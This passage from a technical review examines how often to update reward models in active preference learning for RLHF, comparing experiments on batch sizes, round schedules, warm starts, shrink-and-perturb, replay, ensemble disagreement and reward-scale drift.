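*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) varies the total number of labels instead. A vision language model labels pairs of images of a simulated robot arm, and a preference model trained on those labels guides the robot's learning. The researchers tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per batch without changing how often they collected a batch, so the largest setting used eight times as many labels as the smallest. Five labels per batch gave the worst results on all four tasks, and the other settings hardly differed.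 On two of the tasks, a separate check found the labels no more accurate than guessing, so collecting more of them could hardly have helped. The researchers also picked all pairs at random, so the experiment can't show whether frequent updates improve selection.

### Ten times as many updates in image classification

Hu, Lipton and colleagues (2018) tested update frequency in *Active Learning with Partial Feedback*. They trained image classifiers by asking yes/no questions, such as whether a picture shows a dog. Each answer rules out some of 200 possible classes. They normally retrained the network from random weights after every 30,000 questions. In the version with more frequent updates, they kept this schedule but also paused after every 3,000 questions to train the network briefly on the labels collected so far.

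The experiments compared several rules for choosing the next image and question together. Expected information gain (EIG) picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy of the prediction most. Expected decrease in classes (EDC) picks the question that should rule out the most classes, and expected remaining classes (ERC) picks the question that should leave the fewest. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, first with normal updates and then with ten times as many updates. The full budget is the 827,000 questions that random selection needed to label every image.

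| Share of budget | EIG | EDC | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.3 → 19.9 | 22.0 → 23.1 | 20.7 → 23.5 |
| 20% | 28.9 → 29.3 | 31.9 → 35.2 | 33.0 → 34.2 |
| 30% | 35.1 → 35.2 | 36.3 → 38.7 | 39.1 → 38.2 |
| 40% | 38.4 → 39.1 | 39.7 → 41.0 | 41.9 → 41.7 |
| 50% | 42.0 → 40.6 | 42.0 → 40.9 | 42.7 → 42.6 |

Hu and colleagues say in the main text that frequent updates brought no benefit, but in the appendix that EDC and ERC seem to have benefited. The table shows a small early gain that disappears by 30% of the budget for ERC and by 50% for EDC, and even that gain may be partly noise. For a variant of EDC that picked images at random, accuracy at 30% of the budget was 2.7 points lower with more frequent updates, a difference almost as large as the best gain in the table. Frequent updates also raised the number of questions needed to label every image by 8% for EDC and 6% for ERC.

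The early gains could have another explanation. At a budget that falls between two full retrainings, the frequently updated classifier has trained on more of the answers collected so far, so it could score higher even if the questions it selected were no better.

### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest recent experiment on update frequency. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. It received 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, and the Gemini-based simulated annotator made one choice for each prompt. They used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 more for the final evaluation, which measured the average probability that the annotator preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's.

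The experiment has four arms.

| Arm | Responses come from | Reward model update | Pair to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy | One training run on all labels | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained every 25,600 choices | From scratch every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | A policy updated every 64 choices | Incremental, every 64 choices | Random pair from 16 responses |
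| Online with selection | A policy updated every 64 choices | Incremental, every 64 choices | Pair from 16 responses with the most disagreement |

The online arm with selection needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline arm's result from 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold reductions, on a much narrower range of prompts.

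### Separating selection from updates

The tenfold figure is the product of the gain from selection and the gain from frequent updates. For example, if the online arm without selection needed 60,000 choices to reach the same win rate, frequent updates would account for a factor of 3.3 and selection for a factor of 3. Asghari and colleagues plot a learning curve for each arm but state a saving only for the full method. They conclude that online learning and selection each bring a large gain.

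The evidence for selection is the less confounded of the two. Both online arms generate 16 responses to each prompt, obtain one label and update after every 64 labels. The selecting arm uses an ensemble of 100 small networks to calculate the disagreement on all 120 possible pairs, then sends the pair with the most disagreement to the annotator. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. The selecting arm also has a more complex final stage for its main reward estimate, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change did not improve the other arms.

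One example shows how selection can help. A prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The pair of responses with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so labelling it would be almost useless. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral". Responses from a single policy often repeat one another, so random selection uses labels on pairs with no real difference.

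Selection also affects the policy directly. After each choice, the online method trains the policy on the pair it sent for labelling and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. A more varied labelled pair therefore changes the training data of both the policy and the reward model. The comparison measures the value of selection for the whole system, and some of that value might remain even if the reward model learned nothing extra.

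### What frequent updates contribute

The gain from frequent updates is harder to isolate. Moving from the periodic to the online arm makes updates 400 times as frequent, but it also changes several other parts of the method:

- The periodic arm retrains both models from their original weights, while the online arm keeps adjusting the current ones.
- The online arm adds a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Earlier online methods eventually collapsed without it.
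- The periodic arm trains its policy on random pairs of responses, while the online arm adds pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.
- The periodic arm saves the policy at regular intervals and keeps the version with the best win rate on the tuning prompts.

The third difference could matter a great deal, even though it requires no extra labels. The strength of the reinforcement signal is p − 0.5, where p is the reward model's predicted probability that the response wins. If two random responses differ in score by 0.5, the signal is 0.12, but if the best and worst of 16 differ by 3, it is 0.45. The online policy may therefore learn faster from the same reward model. A periodic arm that also trained on the best and worst responses would show how much of the gain comes from the stronger signal.

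*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) compares updating the reward model incrementally with refitting it to all earlier labels after each batch. With 6,400 actively selected labels in batches of 8, incremental updating reached an accuracy of 70.43%, about the same as refitting, and ran three times as fast. The experiment didn't vary the batch size. It also measured only the reward model's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether incremental updates work equally well for a policy.

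Another difficulty is that the tenfold saving occurs at fewer than 20,000 choices, before the periodic arm first retrains at 25,600. Until it retrains, that arm labels responses from the original policy, as the offline arm does. The policy it produces at 25,600 choices has therefore learned only from those responses. The first policy to benefit from fresher ones appears after 51,200 choices, so only the later parts of the learning curves can show what periodic retraining adds.

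Asghari and colleagues say that periodic retraining helps more as the period gets shorter, but they tested only one period. Shorter periods would soon require much more compute, because every retraining covers all the labels collected so far. Seven periods of 400 batches require 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 periods' worth of training, four times as much as one pass over the same data. Retraining after every batch of 64 would require processing about 4.9 million batches instead of 3,125. Testing a period of 100 or 200 batches would still be feasible, and would show whether most of the gain comes from the first few retrainings, as the theory of batched learning suggests.

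### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match offline training on a billion labels after only a million, a thousandfold saving. This figure is an extrapolation. They fit the following curve to the win rates of each of the two arms:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−c)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate w would be 50%, and c determines how quickly the loss rate, 1 − w, falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the loss rate by 2^(−c).

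The saving grows with n if the online arm with selection has a larger exponent c than the offline arm. Let k be the ratio of the online exponent to the offline one. Increasing the online labels 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, then multiplies the saving by 50^(k − 1). For the saving to rise from 10 to 1,000, k has to be about 2.2. The saving at a million labels would be about 230 with k = 1.8 and about 2,400 with k = 2.4, so a modest error in the fitted exponents changes the projection by a large factor.

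The projection also requires the offline curve to keep its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the size of the experiment's training set. The formula lets both win rates approach 100%, which is probably impossible under this measure. If the original model already gives the best possible answer to a prompt, the trained policy can at best match it, so the simulator will give the policy's answer at most a 50% chance of winning. If this were true of 10% of the prompts, the average win rate could never exceed 95%. Near such a ceiling, both curves would flatten, and the number of labels saved would depend on details the formula leaves out.

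### Early leads and late gains

Zhao and Jun keep the batch size at 50 and vary only the selection rule, but their experiments still provide some evidence on when adaptivity helps. Their reward model consists of a frozen language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and a linear final layer that they retrain after each batch. The comparisons come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and the results are averages over 50 runs with different training and test splits.

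D-optimal selection did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest predicted score gap, started slowly but eventually came close to the best method. Zhao and Jun attribute the difference to adaptivity. In their account, D-optimal selection can cover the feature space efficiently, but it doesn't use the labels it collects, so it can't focus on the pairs that prove difficult. Uncertainty sampling does respond to the labels, but its first choices depend on a model that has learned very little.

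The explanation is plausible, but the paper's formula for D-optimal selection includes the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the current model and therefore on earlier labels. If most predictions are close to 50%, this factor hardly varies and the method behaves like a fixed design. The method may also stall because it keeps reducing uncertainty about weights that no longer affect which response wins.

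The paper's own greedy rule, which subtracts the estimated gap from the uncertainty about that gap, did best throughout. At first the uncertainty is large and varies widely between pairs, so the rule resembles D-optimal selection. As labels accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimated gap has more influence, so the rule becomes more like uncertainty sampling. These results suggest that a developer with a small budget may do nearly as well with one well-spread batch as with many adaptive ones, but only an experiment that varied the number of rounds could confirm this.

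Zhao and Jun also checked whether the better reward models select better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, they generated eight responses with another language model, used each reward model to select one, and scored the selections with two larger reward models. They report their method's gain over a baseline as a percentage of that baseline's gain over random choice. For example, if random responses average 2.0, the baseline's selections 3.0 and their method's selections 3.1, the improvement is 10%. Their method beat all five baselines at all three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

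Uncertainty sampling doesn't always catch up with other methods. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, 40 of the pairs had small score gaps and differed mainly along one shared direction. Uncertainty sampling spent most of its labels on those 40 pairs and learned little about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled the winner for fewer pairs than the other methods had. Updating after every batch didn't prevent this, because uncertainty sampling kept selecting the same kind of pair. The pool was deliberately built to contain such a cluster, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

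### Which round should get the most labels

After choosing the number of rounds, a developer still has to divide the budget among them. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of dividing it, using direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 existing examples, then ran three rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote eight responses to every instruction, and the method selected the pairs whose implied rewards under that policy were closest together. A small reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs.

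All three schedules used 30,000 instructions in total. The table gives the percentage of responses that each evaluator preferred to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 instructions.

| Schedule | Instructions per round | PairRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| Constant | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

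Yang and colleagues recommend the decreasing schedule, suggesting that a better policy after the first round writes better responses for later rounds. But the two evaluators disagree about which schedule is best, and the differences are small. For a win rate of 13% on 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between the best and worst schedules according to GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this standard error implies, because all the policies answer the same instructions. At most, the table shows that leaving half the budget for the last round was probably not an advantage.

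This result is still informative because there are good reasons to expect the opposite. The increasing schedule collects a sixth of its labels on responses from the initial policy, while the decreasing schedule collects half. If fresh responses were the main source of improvement, the increasing schedule should have had an advantage. Bandit schedules also tend to use larger batches later, but they are designed for problems where the options don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. Here, the first round influences every response available for labelling in later rounds.

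### One round against three

Yang and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to testing the effect of the number of rounds. They trained one policy over three rounds, each with 10,000 instructions and 5,000 labels, and another in a single round with all 30,000 instructions and one labelled pair for each. The three-round policy did better with half as many labels.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more rounds, because the two versions also selected pairs differently. Both picked the closest pair among the eight responses to each instruction. The three-round version then ranked these pairs across all the instructions in the round and labelled only the half with the smallest gaps, whereas the single-round version labelled all of them. In a separate one-round experiment, adding the pairs with the largest gaps to a training set of 15,000 made the resulting policy considerably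 worse. The single-round policy may therefore have lost because it trained on pairs that were better left out. Yang and colleagues also attribute the difference to the selection across instructions rather than to the extra rounds.

A fairer comparison of selection rules used a third policy, which also had three rounds of 5,000 labels but was trained on randomly chosen pairs. This policy improved moderately in the first one or two rounds and then got worse, while the policy trained on the closest pairs kept improving. Both policies received fresh responses in each round, so fresh responses alone don't explain the steady improvement.

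The preference for close pairs contradicts the results of Muldrew and colleagues, who did better with pairs whose implied rewards were far apart. The amount of earlier training may explain the difference, because pairs with large gaps produce the larger corrections only while the model is wrong about most of them. Muldrew and colleagues used at most a few hundred labels. The policy of Yang and colleagues had already trained on 10,000 examples and was right about 61% to 63% of the pairs with the largest gaps, so close pairs should give it the larger corrections. The best selection rule may therefore change as labels accumulate, and a researcher who varies the number of rounds under a single rule could mistake a poor match between rule and model for an effect of batch size.

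## Retraining the reward model between rounds

Splitting a labelling budget into more rounds means updating the reward model more often, and how it is updated can change the final model even when the labels stay the same. The three common methods differ in which weights training starts from and which labels it uses.

| Method | Starting weights | Labels used in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The original ones | All labels so far |
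| Warm start | Those from the previous round | All labels so far |
| Incremental update | Those from the previous round | New labels only |

For a reward model built on a language model, retraining from scratch means starting again from the pretrained weights, with a new output layer that produces the score. This discards what the reward model learned from preference labels but keeps what the language model learned from text. In older research on image classifiers, "from scratch" usually meant that all the weights started out random.

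### What retraining from scratch costs

Suppose the budget of B labels arrives in R equal batches and the developer retrains from scratch after each one. After round r, the dataset holds rB/R labels. If every retraining makes one pass over the dataset, the number of labels processed is

(B/R) × (1 + 2 + … + R) = B(R + 1)/2

That is 5.5 times the budget for 10 rounds and about 1,560 times for 3,125 rounds, the number of batches in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues. Making several passes per retraining multiplies these figures.

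Ten rounds of retraining are usually practical, because selection also takes a lot of computing. With 10,000 labels and 20 candidates per label, the reward model scores 200,000 pairs over the whole cycle. Retraining on all the labels collected so far in each of ten equal rounds processes 55,000 pairs in total. Training on a pair takes roughly three times as much computing as scoring it, so retraining takes as much computing as about 165,000 scorings. With 100 rounds, it would take as much as about 1.5 million.

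Retraining takes less compute if the batches grow from round to round. With batches of 625, 625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 labels, retraining on all the labels collected so far after each batch processes 19,375 labels in total, compared with 30,000 for five equal batches. If every round doubles the dataset, the total stays below twice the label budget however many rounds there are.

A warm start also trains on all the labels, so it saves computation only if it needs fewer passes than training from scratch. An incremental update uses each label only in the round when it was collected, so the total computation doesn't depend on the number of rounds, R. This makes it feasible to update after every 64 choices, as Asghari and colleagues did.

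### Why a warm start can generalise worse

Discarding a model that already fits most of the data seems wasteful. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) tested keeping the learned weights in image classifiers. Ash and Adams trained a network on half of a dataset until it converged, then trained on the whole dataset, starting from either the learned weights or new random ones. The table gives the percentage of held-out images that an 18-layer network classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers.

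| Dataset | Half the data | All data, warm start | All data, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the second half of the data raised accuracy by 7.5 points for a network trained from scratch but by only 3.9 for the warm-started one. A developer who had paid for those labels and used a warm start would have lost about half their value, and could not have seen this in the training results because both networks fitted the training data equally well. When Ash and Adams added random images in batches of 1,000, the warm start saved a great deal of time, but the accuracy gap widened as the data accumulated.

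Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, narrowed the gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch but didn't close it. Across all combinations of four minibatch sizes and three learning rates, some warm-started networks matched those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore little resemblance to their starting weights. Stopping the first phase of training early didn't help much either, because a few passes over half the data were enough to do damage.

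They think the likely cause is an imbalance between old and new examples. A network that already fits the old examples gets small gradients from them and much larger gradients from the new ones. The Bradley-Terry loss can produce the same imbalance. If a reward model has fitted an old label with a score gap of 3, that label produces a gradient of about 0.05 with respect to the gap, while a new label that contradicts an equally confident prediction produces about 0.95. Training may then adjust the existing solution to fit the new labels instead of finding one that fits all the labels.

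Logistic regression lost little accuracy from a warm start, reaching 33.3% on CIFAR-10 instead of 33.8%. Its loss function has no separate local minima where training can get stuck, so the starting point matters little if training runs long enough. The same is true of a Bradley-Terry reward model that is linear in fixed features.

### Shrinking the weights before training

Ash and Adams found a remedy that keeps most of the speed of a warm start. Before each round, their shrink-and-perturb method replaces every weight θ with

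λθ + ε

where λ is between 0 and 1 and ε is a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. Without the noise, λ = 1 gives an ordinary warm start. With λ = 0, only random weights remain. In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of training from scratch and took much less time.

In a simple network with L layers of weights, ReLU activations and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by a positive factor λ multiplies the output by λ^L. In a four-layer reward model of this kind, λ = 0.6 shrinks all score gaps to 0.6⁴, or 13%, of their former size. The ranking of responses stays the same, but a gap of 3 becomes 0.39 and the predicted preference falls from 95% to 60%. An old label that agrees with the prediction then produces a correction of strength 0.40 instead of 0.05, and a new label that contradicts it produces one of 0.60 instead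 of 0.95. The new label's correction is now 1.5 times as strong as the old label's, down from 20 times.

Adding noise alone could raise accuracy to 54.4%, but training then took 165 minutes. Training from random starting weights reached 55.2% in 34 minutes.

Shrinking every weight towards zero could damage what a pretrained language model learned from text. A developer could instead shrink only the change since pretraining, which moves the weights part of the way back to their pretrained values. This is easy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and stores the change separately as the product of small trained matrices. Ash and Adams did not test this version, so the developer would have to check whether it keeps the benefit.

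### From image classifiers to reward models

The later study *Deep Active Learning* (Gashi, Deng and Elezi, 2024) found that the gap between training from scratch and continued training shrank with more data instead of growing. It started with 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and used entropy to choose 1,000 more in each cycle. Training from scratch was about 4 percentage points better in the second and third cycles, but the advantage then faded until the two methods performed equally well.

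The learning rate may explain the different pattern. Gashi and colleagues normally trained at a rate of 0.1 for most of each run, 100 times the rate in Ash and Adams's main experiments. A rate that high may have erased most of the old solution. They recommend training from scratch, especially in early cycles. In their main comparison, entropy selection beat random selection by only 1.4 points in the second cycle and about 2.5 in the third, so how they retrained the network mattered more at that stage than how they chose the images.

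Small batches still did worse when the network was retrained from scratch. Batches of 1,000 beat batches of 500 by 3.5 to 4 points when the dataset held 2,000 or 3,000 images. Gashi and colleagues suggest that small batches contain only very hard images and bias the network towards them. Retraining from scratch can't correct such a bias because it comes from the data.

Ash and Adams saw the same problem outside images, in a small recurrent network that classified film reviews. But that network also started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model.

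In another experiment, more relevant to pretrained models, they trained a network on one image dataset and then continued training it on part of another. Starting from the pretrained weights often helped when the second dataset was small, but with more data, starting from random weights often did better. A few thousand labels is probably still a small dataset for a reward model, so it makes sense to start from pretrained weights. The experiment doesn't show whether the previous round's weights would be a better start than the pretrained ones.

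The argument from gradients suggests that the answer depends on how closely the reward model fits its old labels. Suppose people prefer one response 73% of the time and the model predicts exactly that. A label then produces a correction of size 0.27 with probability 0.73 and 0.73 with probability 0.27, an average of 0.39. Old and new labels produce the same average correction as long as the model hasn't memorised individual answers. If it has, the old labels produce almost no correction. A reward model that makes one pass over noisy human labels should therefore be at less risk than an image classifier trained until it makes no mistakes.

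Before each update, a developer can compare the model's loss on old labels with its loss on new ones. The new labels for this comparison should come from randomly chosen pairs, because the acquisition function favours pairs that are hard to predict. A large difference is a reason to retrain from scratch or to shrink the weights first.

### Forgetting early labels

Training on new labels alone takes less compute than a warm start but does nothing to preserve what the model learned from the old ones. Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Accelerating Batch Active Learning Using Continual Learning Techniques*. In each round, they used entropy to choose 5% of the dataset, then trained the existing network on those images alone until it converged. The network did well on the newest batch, but its accuracy on earlier batches dropped sharply. Validation accuracy stopped improving,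 so the later labels brought almost no benefit.

By the end, the network did worse on the old images chosen by active learning than on images it had never trained on. This is partly because selecting by entropy favours difficult images. Accuracy on the first batch, which was chosen at random, fell only to about the validation accuracy.

The remedy is to replay old labels. In the simplest version, each training step mixes new examples with others drawn at random from earlier rounds. With one old label for every new one and a single pass over each batch, training processes about 2B labels in total, compared with 5.5B for ten retrainings from scratch. But an even mixture gives recent labels too much influence. In the tenth of ten equal rounds, the new batch makes up 10% of the data but half of every training step. One method proposed by Das and colleagues corrects this by weighting the loss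 on each part by its share of the data, here 0.1 for the new batch and 0.9 for the replayed examples.

Other versions also store the network's outputs for each example at the end of the round in which it first trained on that example. The loss then penalises changes in those outputs. In their own methods, Das and colleagues compare the stored and current probabilities, partly so that the raw outputs can all shift by the same constant, which does not affect the prediction. This would suit a reward model, because its scores can also shift by a constant without changing its predictions. One risk is that the penalty also preserves an early model's mistakes.

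Across six datasets, replay cut training time to about a third while keeping accuracy. In the one text task, BERT, a pretrained language model, judged whether sentences were grammatical after training on 200 to 1,000 labels. For every dataset and budget, at least one of the five replay methods matched retraining from scratch, but a developer has to pick a method in advance, without knowing which will match. Simple random replay was the fastest on two image datasets and lost only a little accuracy there, but it did less well on some of the others. The methods that used stored outputs were more reliable.

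### A frozen backbone with small heads

Retraining takes much less computation if the developer freezes the language model (the backbone) and trains only a small network (the head) on its outputs, as Shen and colleagues did. With 4,096 numbers per response at two bytes each, the outputs for 10,000 labelled pairs take up about 164 megabytes. The developer can store them and retrain the head from scratch after every round, so there is little reason to use a warm start.

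Updating only the last layer requires good features from the start. Ash and Adams trained an image network on half the data, then updated only its last layer on the full dataset. It reached 48.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.5% for a full warm start and 56.0% for training from scratch. A pretrained language model has learned its features from far more data, so the drop in accuracy should be smaller. But a developer who fine-tunes the whole reward model on a small seed set and then freezes its features would take a similar risk.

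### Using each label only once

The one-pass update that Li and colleagues propose for a linear head needs no replay. As in the Fisher information, z is the difference in features, w the weights and p the predicted probability that the person picks response A. Let y be 1 if the person does pick A and 0 otherwise. Each label changes the weights to

w + η M⁻¹ (y − p) z

The constant η sets the size of the step. If the new weights fall outside a preset range, the algorithm moves them back into it. The matrix M is

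M = cI + Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ + η p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The sum covers the earlier labels, the last term is for the current label, and c is a positive constant. M is therefore close to the Fisher information collected so far, and multiplying by its inverse makes the steps small in directions the model has already learned a lot about.

The earlier example has one weight for detail and one for politeness. Suppose η and c are 1 and every p is 0.5. After 100 labels on the pair Detail 1, another label on that pair changes the detail weight by 0.5 × 2/102, or about 0.01. The first label on the Politeness pair changes the politeness weight by 0.5 × 1.5/1.56, or 0.48. The model can therefore learn about politeness quickly without losing what it has learned about detail. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't protect the detail weight this way, because it applies the same learning rate to both weights.

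Refitting after every label becomes slower as the dataset grows. The refit after label t makes on the order of log t passes over t labels, so T refits take time of order T² log T. The one-pass updates take time of order T in total and don't require storing old labels, so storage doesn't grow with T. With 4,096 features, however, M has nearly 17 million entries, and Li and colleagues use an approximation that avoids computing it in full.

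Their comparison with refitting, mentioned earlier, used 6,400 labels in batches of 8 and features from Llama-3-8B. The table adds the results for random selection. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Selection | Update | Accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refitting | 69.5% | 4,876 |
| Active | Refitting | 69.8% | 4,982 |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 |
| Active | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 |

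Compared with refitting, the one-pass update lost about half a point of accuracy with random selection and gained about as much with active selection. The standard deviations range from 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the two updates are probably about equally accurate. The one-pass update saved much less time than the theory might suggest. A complete pass over the data after each of the 800 batches would process about 400 times as many labels as a single pass, but refitting took only 3.3 times as long. Either refitting did much less than a full pass each time, or other work, such as selection, took up most of the time.

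This comparison uses preference labels and a modern language model, so it is more relevant to reward models than the image experiments are. But it applies only to training a linear layer. If the backbone changes too, the matrix M describes features that no longer exist, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Labels that go through many rounds

With a warm start and three passes per round, the model trains on a seed label 30 times over ten rounds, but on a label from the last batch only three times. If an annotator misclicked in the seed set, the model can memorise the mistake over many passes. It may also become confident about similar pairs, so entropy-based selection stops choosing them and the developer is less likely to buy the labels that would correct the error.

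Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, retrained their text models from scratch in every round as a precaution against overfitting early data, citing an observation by Hu and colleagues. They didn't compare this with a warm start. They labelled 2% of each dataset per round until they reached 50%. Over 25 rounds, even one pass through the labelled data per retraining would process 13 times as many examples as the final labelled set contains.

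A developer can keep the warm start and reduce the imbalance by making fewer passes per round or by sampling recent labels more often. Sampling them too often makes the model forget early labels again, so it helps to track accuracy on both early and recent labels.

### Ensemble members that grow alike

Disagreement between reward models is useful only if it falls because the labels have reduced uncertainty about the reward. With a warm start, it can also fall because the models have trained for longer on the same data. Suppose three heads differ in one weight, with values of −1, 0 and 1, and each round of training moves every head 20% of the way towards the value that best fits the labels. After ten rounds, the spread is 0.8¹⁰ of its original size, or about 11%. The spread would shrink by the same amount even if there were only ten labels and the best-fitting value was very uncertain.

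If the ensemble members are linear heads on a frozen backbone, enough training can make them identical. Starting every member from the same trained reward model is worse, because the members are then identical from the start.

Retraining each head from its own random weights keeps the number of training passes from growing with the number of rounds. Another option is to give each head a different random sample of the labels. The heads then have different best-fitting values, which move closer together as evidence accumulates. Adding separate noise to each head also makes the heads disagree, but that disagreement may have little to do with what the labels leave uncertain.

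The developer can detect the fault with a fixed set of labelled pairs kept out of training. If the heads disagree less on those pairs from one round to the next but predict the labels no better, the drop in disagreement probably comes from longer training.

### Shifting reward scales

Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so two reward models trained on the same data can differ by a constant. The spread of the scores can also change between rounds, and it may grow because the model predicts preferences more reliably or because it has overfitted.

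Either change can break a rule that uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer buys labels only for pairs with a predicted score gap below 0.5. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 38% of the pool qualifies. If retraining triples all the gaps, only 13% does. Taking the b pairs with the smallest gaps avoids this problem, because multiplying every gap by the same factor doesn't change their order.

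Thresholds on single scores are also sensitive to the constant. Suppose a developer treats responses scoring above 5 as good enough. In one round, a reference set of responses has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. After retraining, the same set has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, so the threshold is a third of a standard deviation above the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of these responses that pass rises from about 2% to 37%.

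The developer can prevent this by rescaling the scores after each round to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the same reference responses. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores this way once. Rescaling doesn't remove the separate constant for each prompt. The developer can remove it by subtracting the score of a fixed response to the same prompt, which requires scoring one more response. The developer still needs the original spread of the scores to predict preferences.

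*CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026), a method for image classification, also uses fixed reference points. It measures how widely the network's features vary within each class relative to the differences between classes, a ratio that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the features. It applies a penalty when the ratio rises above a target set at the start, and keeps some labelled images out of training for monitoring. On a dataset with 100 classes, adding the penalty to entropy selection improved accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. A penalty of constant strength did slightly better than one adjusted by monitoring the ratio, so the experiments support the penalty more than the continual adjustment.

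### Optimiser state and learning rates

A developer can carry over the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of a step. If the averages come from the end of the previous round, when gradients were small, the first steps on new labels can be too large.

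Suppose a weight's gradients had been about 0.05 in size with alternating signs, and the new labels then produce ten gradients of 0.5 in a row. With Adam's usual settings, the tenth step is about 4.6 times the learning rate if the developer keeps the old averages, but equal to the learning rate if they reset them. Resetting is easy, but it doesn't solve the main problem with warm starts. Ash and Adams reset Adam for each batch of 1,000 images, and their warm-started networks still did worse.

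Many learning rate schedules reduce the rate almost to zero by the end of training. If the next round continues at that rate, the new labels hardly change the model, but returning to the full rate can overwrite what the model has already learned. Retraining from scratch avoids this choice because every run follows a complete schedule.

### Carrying over some parts and resetting others

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mixes these options. The system uses direct preference optimisation to train a language model towards several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each label records which of two responses is better on one objective. Each objective has its own estimator, a small set of LoRA weights on a frozen backbone, which predicts the labels for that objective.

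The system is designed to find labels that would change the language model in new ways. A possible label's score is the difference between the language model's implied preference and the estimator's prediction, multiplied by how new the resulting change would be. The system measures novelty with a coverage matrix that it keeps for each objective. This matrix plays the same role as the information matrix in D-optimal selection.

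| Part of the system | What happens between rounds |
|---|---|
| Language model's weights | Carried over |
| Estimators' weights | Carried over |
| Coverage matrices | Carried over |
| Frozen backbone and reference model | Never change |
| Language model's optimiser state and learning-rate schedule | Reset |
| Earlier labels | Stored, but not used again to train the language model |

Keeping the reference model fixed gives the implied rewards the same zero point in every round. The estimators train for 500 steps on the random labels from the first round, then for 30 steps on the new labels after each later round. Over six rounds, the first sixth of the labels therefore accounts for at least 77% of an estimator's training steps. This limits both forgetting and how much the estimators can learn from later labels. The early training seems to matter, since omitting the first 500 steps lowered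 the average reward in every round on all three datasets with Llama-3.2-3B.

Carrying over the coverage matrices is risky when the old labels are no longer used in training. The language model can forget what it learned from those labels while the matrices still record their directions as covered, so the system may not buy similar labels again. The matrices also contain features calculated with earlier versions of the language model, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that these features drift.

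Their method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of language model and dataset, with existing reward models supplying the labels. All the methods compared trained the language model in the same way, so the result supports the selection rule, not the choice of what to carry over. Some competing methods lost reward in later rounds. Forgetting may have contributed, but the experiments don't separate it from the effects of selection.

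Testing this would take little compute. Each run collected 300 labels in each of six rounds, so one pass per round over all the labels so far would process 6,300 labels in total, compared with 1,800 for one pass per round over only the new ones. Whether the old labels would help also depends on how much the language model's responses have changed since people or simulators provided those labels.

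## Bias, noise and evaluation when the model chooses its own data

An acquisition function is designed to pick unusual comparisons, so the labelled data doesn't represent the comparisons the reward model will later score. Selecting by entropy, for example, fills the training set with close calls, while the finished model may mostly score responses that clearly differ in quality. Because training minimises the average loss over the labels collected, it gives too much weight to the kinds of pair the acquisition function selects most often.

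The mix of training pairs matters more when the reward model cannot fit all the comparisons at once. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the model has only a single weight for length. If most of the selected pairs contain answers over 300 words, the weight comes out negative, and the model ranks answers under 300 words in the wrong order. A model that could learn the turning point would fit both ranges, so the mix would matter less.

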